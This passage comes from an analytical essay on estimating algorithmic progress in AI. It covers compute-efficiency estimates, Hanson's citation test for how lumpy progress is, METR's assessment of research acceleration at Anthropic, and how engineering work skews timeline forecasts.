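Ho returned to the subject in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of the available estimates. The 2024 study had put the gain at about 3× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single scale so that models from different years can be compared. Its main method gives 6× a year, according to Ho's review. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16–60×, based on how little compute developers needed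 to match results others had already achieved.

Part of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. MIRI's includes training after pretraining, which the 2024 study left out. It may also include distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. In one early case that Ho describes, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of its training compute. This is a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only if you ignore the compute used to train the larger model.

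Estimates of algorithmic progress differ partly because few models have reliable figures for both compute and performance, so comparing a single unusual pair can produce an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Continuing at that pace for a year would multiply compute efficiency by 5¹², or about 240 million. More elaborate statistical studies tend to assume that every company's methods are equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have made the 2024 estimate up to nine times too high.

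Ho's own best guess is now that methods become about 10× as efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. But Ho finds the implications hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year the newer model's methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs don't look very different. Ho thinks better data and a few scale-dependent changes help explain this, but isn't sure they are enough to account for a gain that large.

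Ho is also cautious about the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, calling the extrapolation heroic and noting that the transformer's advantage might grow at a different rate at larger scales. Scale-dependence also does not easily explain the year before Ho's review, when models improved a lot without much growth in training compute. Better data seems to be a more plausible explanation for that period.

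### Methods that only one company has

Some of the remaining differences may come from methods that companies keep to themselves. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens and colleagues looked for these by comparing scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They fitted the equation

*Y* = β₀ + β log *C* + δₜ + νⱼ + ε

where *Y* is a model's score and *C* is its training compute. The term δₜ captures progress shared by everyone at time *t*, νⱼ captures the consistent advantage of company *j*, and ε is whatever is left over for that particular model. They then used the Shapley value to divide the variation in scores among these terms.

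Across all the models, training compute explained 32% of the variation. Company advantages, which Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce", explained 14–34%, and model-specific factors explained 32–47%, depending on which models they included. Secret sauce could include an unpublished algorithm, but also better data, more careful tuning or a habit of preparing models for this kind of test. Faster cluster software would mostly not count toward it, because it increases *C*.

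These percentages explain why some models score higher than others, not why models in general have improved. If every company used the same amount of compute, compute would explain none of the differences between their models, even if a thousandfold increase since the previous decade had caused most of the progress. The study does show that a model's compute and date leave much of its performance unexplained, and that some companies do consistently better than others.

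Anthropic evidently thinks it has knowledge that would help its competitors. When METR published its assessment in November 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was studying how fast Anthropic does research, so the removed evidence may not be about training methods specifically.

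### What "algorithmic" means in Anthropic's account

Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling rule, entered this debate when he published Anthropic's loss curve. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had recently been so fast that it dominated the growth in model capabilities. He thought a company might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single training run. Kaplan has seen data that outsiders haven't, so his account is strong evidence that larger training runs alone don't explain recent progress. Whether it is also evidence for new ideas depends on what "algorithmic" covers.

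If Kaplan is using "algorithmic progress" as most analysts do, it covers everything that improves a model except the compute used to train it. That would include new designs and optimizers, but also cleaner data, better settings and better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of these practice environments, which would count as algorithmic progress even though building and maintaining them takes a good deal of engineering.

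The figure of 10²⁶ FLOP also leaves out a lot of computing. Anthropic has said the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. But Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies also need it for experiments and generating synthetic data. Suppose a company spends 10²⁶ FLOP on its final training run and nine times as much on experiments and data. An analyst who counts only the final run will credit algorithms with improvements that took ten times as much compute. Another reader in the same discussion noted that the 10²⁶ FLOP claim covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones may have used more.

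Pretraining loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, as it does with OpenAI's o3. Measured this way, Anthropic made almost no progress from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, although its score on an index of general capability rose from 130 to 140.5. A single test can also mislead readers about the size of a gain. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much effective compute under the Chinchilla scaling rule. A rise from 98% to 99% on an exam would then represent a roughly 90-fold increase in effective compute, though most people would barely notice it on a graph.

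We can learn little from Kaplan's statement about the engineers who run Anthropic's clusters. Higher utilization gives a training run more FLOP in the same time, so it counts as compute, not algorithmic progress. If it also lets researchers test twice as many ideas in a month, some of those ideas will make later models more efficient, and that gain will count as algorithmic progress, though the engineers helped produce it too.

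## What forecasters infer about breakthroughs and scaling

In 2018, Robin Hanson proposed using citations to help settle a dispute about how lumpy AI progress would be, meaning how much of it would come from a few large advances instead of many small ones. If progress is very lumpy, one discovery might put a team far ahead of everyone else with little warning. Otherwise, many teams will probably advance together, and outsiders will have time to see powerful AI coming. Hanson, who expected small steps, had debated this for about a decade with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thought a sudden leap was likely.

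### Hanson's citation test

Hanson reasoned that larger advances attract more citations, so a field with lumpier progress should also have lumpier citations, with a few papers taking an unusually large share. But most fields follow the same citation curve once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, according to a review published in *Science* that March. A paper with 50 citations in a field that averages ten then counts the same as one with 15 in a field that averages three.

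Hanson therefore expected progress in machine learning to be about as lumpy as progress elsewhere, and research on innovation suggests most progress comes in small steps. He did not calculate the figures for machine learning, but he said an unusually lumpy citation pattern could change his mind.

Lumpiness matters to forecasters because it affects the chance of an early surprise. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from 2019, Hanson gave the example of an advance that is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 every year, or about 2.5% over five years. Suppose it instead takes *n* equal steps, one after another, each as unpredictable as the single discovery. The average is still 200 years, but the standard deviation, which measures how far the real date is likely to fall from the average,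 becomes

σ = 200 / √*n* years

With 100 steps, that is 20 years, and arrival within five years is practically impossible. Hanson thought AI was closer to the 100-step case and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

A century now looks far too long. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research writes in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that by April 2026, AI models could often complete tasks that would take the best human experts many months, as long as the results were cheap and easy to check. But this doesn't show that Hanson was wrong about lumpiness, because lumpiness determines the spread around the average, not the average itself. If each small step takes a month, researchers can complete a hundred of them in just over eight years.

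### What counts as a lump

Yudkowsky's main example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used no knowledge from human players, but it beat earlier programs that had learned from human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a single change of method can quickly replace a great deal of accumulated detail.

Hanson replied that one unusually large event, such as a big earthquake, should barely change anyone's view of how such events are distributed. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence. In the interview with AI Impacts, he agreed that AlphaGo was a lump, but thought it was no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

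A more recent candidate is the reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared several ways of fitting the trend in four measures of capability. On three of the measures, reasoning models showed a one-off jump followed by improvement two to three times as fast as that of other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. However, Epoch AI notes that developers made several changes within the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. The apparent breakthrough may therefore combine several advances.

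A reader of Hanson's post made a similar point about the first atomic bomb. Many small improvements each did nothing to increase the largest possible explosion, until together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. Hanson has described the opposite pattern, in which a big insight needs many small ones to make it work, so its effects arrive gradually. Much infrastructure work could fit either description. For example, a training run that fails every hour may produce no useful model until a series of dull repairs suddenly allows it to produce a very good one.

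### Why citations can't settle the dispute

Hanson added a caveat to the post that citations might depend on how an advance ranks within its field rather than on how large it is. Suppose the three best advances in one field cut costs by factors of 100, 10 and 2, while those in another cut them by factors of 3, 2.5 and 2. If the best paper in each field gets 1,000 citations, the second 300 and the third 100, the citation counts are identical even though the first field is much lumpier. Hanson thought it would be surprising if citations worked this way.

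The problem may be more serious than he acknowledged. If citation patterns look alike in nearly every field, either nearly every field is equally lumpy or citations are a poor measure of lumpiness. The Matthew effect, by which well-cited papers attract further citations, could produce similar patterns in fields with very different histories. A forecaster could then learn very little from an ordinary citation pattern in machine learning.

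A better test would measure the size of each advance directly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes account for 88% of one kind of efficiency gain. This suggests that progress in methods has come mostly from a few large advances, although the estimate depends on a long extrapolation.

Another reader objected that companies keep their most important advances secret, as they do in marketing and financial trading, so those advances never enter the citation data. Hanson answered that people who called machine learning lumpy were pointing to published results, and there were plenty of those to test. This is a fair reply to people like Yudkowsky who cite a famous paper, but it doesn't help a forecaster who wants to know how lumpy progress is when unpublished advances are included.

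A thought experiment shows how much unpublished work could matter. Two fields publish equivalent papers and collect the same citations. In each, published methods make training eight times as efficient. The best method doubles efficiency, and 20 smaller ones together quadruple it. In the second field, engineers also achieve a hundredfold gain through unpublished infrastructure work. That is far more than anyone has measured for software in AI, but a smaller gain would show the same thing. The table gives two versions of the second field.

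| | Unpublished infrastructure work | Total gain | Largest advance's share of log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First field | None | 8× | 33% |
| Second field, many small fixes | 100 fixes worth 100× together | 800× | 10% |
| Second field, one new system | One system worth 100× | 800× | 69% |

The citation test gives the same result in all three cases. The hidden work could make the second field much more or much less lumpy than the first, and a forecaster who has only the papers can't tell which.

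### Three ways the record can mislead

The published record can distort forecasts in at least three ways, which don't all favor the same conclusion.

Giving named ideas too much credit makes breakthroughs look necessary. Someone who reads a timeline from AlexNet to ResNet to the transformer sees a new idea every few years and may assume that the next stage of AI requires another. If much of the progress in between came from engineering, more engineering might be enough to reach that stage.

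Counting engineering as compute makes scaling look automatic. A graph of training compute shows each new cluster only as a higher point, so it seems that anyone with enough money can extend the line. The graph doesn't show that Microsoft was at one point unsure it could build the cluster OpenAI wanted.

Hiding recent algorithms makes it look as if researchers have invented little of importance since 2017. Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good example. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model, quotes Anthropic as attributing the gains it could identify to human research while withholding the details as "research-sensitive". Outsiders had to guess what had happened. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered several explanations:

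- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic had been behind on this measure and caught up.
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusual amount, which it couldn't keep repeating.
- The models were learning general skills for working as agents, so the faster improvement would continue.
- AI was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd doubted this one.

These imply very different forecasts, and a single score couldn't distinguish between them.

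Greenblatt tried to estimate the compute behind Mythos from what was known about Anthropic's chips. A large cluster of Amazon's Trainium chips could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations a month at peak speed. Greenblatt assumed three months of training on a third of the cluster at 30% utilization:

1.7 × 10²⁷ × 3 × 1/3 × 0.30 ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A reader who assumed a different number of chips and 40% utilization got 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Both the reader and Greenblatt had to guess how well Anthropic's engineers could run the cluster. Many 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, though Mythos may have been an exception. If it wasn't, Greenblatt's estimate was at least five times too high, and anyone who relied on it credited compute with gains that came from better methods.

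### Why the errors have no fixed effect on timelines

A skewed record can make forecasts either too early or too late, so readers can't correct for it by shifting every forecast in the same direction.

Suppose that AI will reach some level of ability when effective compute has grown a millionfold, and that effective compute has so far grown tenfold a year. On a log scale, half of each year's growth came from training compute and half from algorithms that companies kept secret. A forecaster who can't see the algorithms attributes all of the growth to training compute.

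| What happens next | Forecast | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows half as fast on a log scale, algorithms improve as before | 12 years | 8 years |
| Compute grows as before, algorithms stop improving | 6 years | 12 years |

In the first case, the forecaster expects half an order of magnitude a year but the real rate is three quarters, so the forecast is four years too long. In the second, the forecaster expects a full order of magnitude a year but the real rate is half, so the forecast is six years too short. Both errors come from the same mistake about the past.

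The other distortions can also bias a forecast in either direction. Someone who overrates breakthroughs will expect a long wait if they think breakthroughs are rare, but will worry more about next year if they think one could come at any time. Someone who treats scaling as automatic will overestimate its pace if skilled engineers run short, and underestimate it if AI takes over the engineering and does it faster.

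### Treating engineering as its own input

Some forecasters reduce these errors by accounting for engineering separately. At the start of April 2026, Greenblatt estimated that AI tools helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as a 1.6-fold increase in their working speed would have, up from about 1.4-fold at the beginning of the year. "Engineering" here includes deciding what to build and meeting colleagues as well as writing code.

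Estimates of AI's benefit depend heavily on how the benefit is defined. People often ask how long their current work would take without AI, and the answer might be 3 to 20 times as long. But their current work has shifted toward tasks that AI does well, including some that weren't worth doing before. Greenblatt instead asks how big an increase in their own working speed people would need in exchange for giving up the tools.

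Greenblatt thought the 1.6-fold speedup in engineering made overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is one part of research labor and researchers also need compute to run experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of overall progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and spending on data.

A formula from a later post by Greenblatt, which Tadepalli quotes, makes it possible to follow the reduction:

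software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose faster engineering makes research labor as a whole 1.5 times as productive. With the same research compute, software progress becomes 1.5^0.55 ≈ 1.25 times as fast. If software supplies 60% of overall progress, the total speedup is 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 1.15, and if it supplies 80%, the total is 1.20. The table repeats the calculation for larger gains in labor productivity.

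| Gain in research labor | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.25× | 1.15–1.20× |
| 4× | 2.1× | 1.7–1.9× |
| 10× | 3.5× | 2.5–3.0× |

The fourfold gain is roughly what Anthropic seemed to claim for Mythos. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt complained that Anthropic's meaning was unclear and guessed that the real figure for labor was about 1.55x.

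Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from faster progress to the labor it would require. If overall progress doubles while training compute grows at its old rate, better methods have to arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, so labor has to increase by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers who work faster also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so after several months they need an even larger boost to keep up the pace, which Cotra roughly estimates at tenfold. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a boost of about twelvefold.

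These models clearly improve on counting famous papers, but they still leave out some infrastructure work. In them, engineers affect the result only by helping to find better methods. Training compute is a separate quantity that grows on its own, although in practice engineers have to make each larger cluster usable.

### METR's view inside Anthropic

The calculations by Greenblatt and Cotra depend on how fast progress is inside a company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to measure this. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic had invited them, and METR doesn't accept payment for such work, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI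 development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

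Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration was as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

METR called its estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration substantially uncertain, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

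Bot Mutiny reports that the material METR saw but could not describe publicly included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Because Anthropic redacted this material, readers know roughly how much faster its models improved, but not whether the improvement came from a few large discoveries or thousands of small fixes. METR did say that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

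Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. On a graph that includes Anthropic's unreleased models, the faster trend continues. A forecaster without the internal data might have mistaken a lasting acceleration for one breakthrough.

Careful outsiders underestimated the pace. Mowshowitz points out that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration. The top of Greenblatt's range meets the bottom of METR's, so the new figures don't strictly rule out his forecast.

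Anthropic also claimed less in public than it estimated in private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it might plausibly have passed that level. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

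Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company reaches a threshold when progress is twice as fast as before and AI is plausibly the reason, rather than more compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, but the company could conclude that it hasn't if it attributed the same acceleration mainly to compute.

### Tadepalli's reply about research compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in research compute, which Tadepalli thinks Anthropic expanded as AI sped up its staff's work.

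In Tadepalli's version of Greenblatt's formula, AI makes labor *K* times as productive. If each additional unit of compute costs the same, the company does best by multiplying its research compute by *K* as well. Software progress then rises by

*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

To double software progress this way, AI only has to make researchers twice as productive, but with research compute fixed, it would have to make them 2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5 times as productive. On a log scale, labor accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute.

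The assumption about cost is doubtful, because Anthropic would have to buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers. Tadepalli concedes this, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, but calculates that AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. The summary also quotes an Anthropic researcher who was limited by ideas and compute but "no longer bottlenecked on code".

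Tadepalli has no internal figures for the growth in research compute and infers it from Anthropic's incentives. The argument shows that METR's 80% can't be a simple measure of what AI did alone, but it doesn't establish that 44% is the right replacement. Research compute also needs people to build schedulers, storage and communication software, so some of the 36% that the formula attributes to compute belongs to infrastructure engineers.

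If research compute did contribute this much to the acceleration, governments could slow AI development more effectively by limiting that compute. Someone who credited the acceleration entirely to clever AI systems might overlook this option.

### OpenAI's uneven automation

OpenAI's data come from its own staff and cover individual tasks. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress would probably rise less than these activity measures because research has many potential bottlenecks. In November, OpenAI published a second report with the same main title, on where AI agents succeed and fail.

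The coding agents completed, without human help, an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

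Monitoring training runs and writing serving code are both infrastructure work. AI agents can now do much of the "babysitting" that GPT-4's training run needed, but they still have difficulty writing serving code. A single estimate of how much AI speeds up "engineering" doesn't show this difference.

The slower task can limit the whole team. Suppose engineers divide their time equally between monitoring and serving code, and AI makes monitoring ten times as fast without affecting the other half. The overall speedup is

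1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8

Even instant monitoring would only double the team's output. Engineers could move to the remaining work, but a forecaster would still need to know which tasks AI does badly and how much they delay everything else.

OpenAI's success rates don't measure speedups, and researchers may give agents tasks they expect the agents to complete. Still, the rapid improvement suggests that engineering could soon be easier to obtain than it was when companies built the models these histories describe. A forecaster who learned from GPT-4's development that a big training run needs hundreds of people might expect delays that no longer occur.

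### Forecasts that ignore credit altogether

Many forecasters could reply that how credit is assigned doesn't matter for their work. They plot training compute or benchmark scores against time and extend the line. Infrastructure work has already affected the slope, whether or not anyone cited it, so giving engineers more credit wouldn't change the forecast.

The argument's fifth premise faces a strong objection. Greenblatt, Cotra and METR rely on compute, benchmarks and reports from staff, not on citation counts or histories. Hanson proposed the citation test in 2018, when far fewer measurements were available. A trend can also be more reliable than a detailed explanation, because someone who adds up separate causes may leave one out.

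But a trend continues only if the inputs behind it keep growing, including those that nobody recorded. A forecaster might extend the trend in training compute to a cluster of a million GPUs. At Llama 3's rate of 3.3 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 GPUs per week, that cluster would have 3,300 a week, or one every three minutes. If each interruption stopped the whole job for ten minutes, training would hardly advance. The forecast is reasonable only if engineers reduce the failure rate, recover much faster or keep most of the cluster working when part of it fails.

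Infrastructure engineers may well solve the problems that further scaling raises, since they have solved such problems repeatedly. A forecaster who extends a scaling trend is betting that they will, even if the graph doesn't measure their work.

Trends also break when inputs change. Cotra and Denain date the change in OpenAI's pretraining loss trend to February 2026. Over the next nine months, the loss fell by about 0.117, compared with the 0.017 or so expected at the earlier rate. A drop that large would previously have taken more than five years. A forecaster extending the older data would have missed this, however good the data were. Someone who knew about the company's research, data and clusters might have predicted it.

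Credit therefore matters little to a trend forecast unless one input changes quickly, as engineering labor appears to be doing now that AI performs so much of it. A forecaster then has to estimate how much the old trend depended on that input, which is hard to learn from the published record.

Companies could supply better evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs and how developers allocate their compute, and it gives some of the company's own figures. If companies published both measures regularly, outsiders could check whether research compute rises along with AI's share of the work, as Tadepalli assumes.
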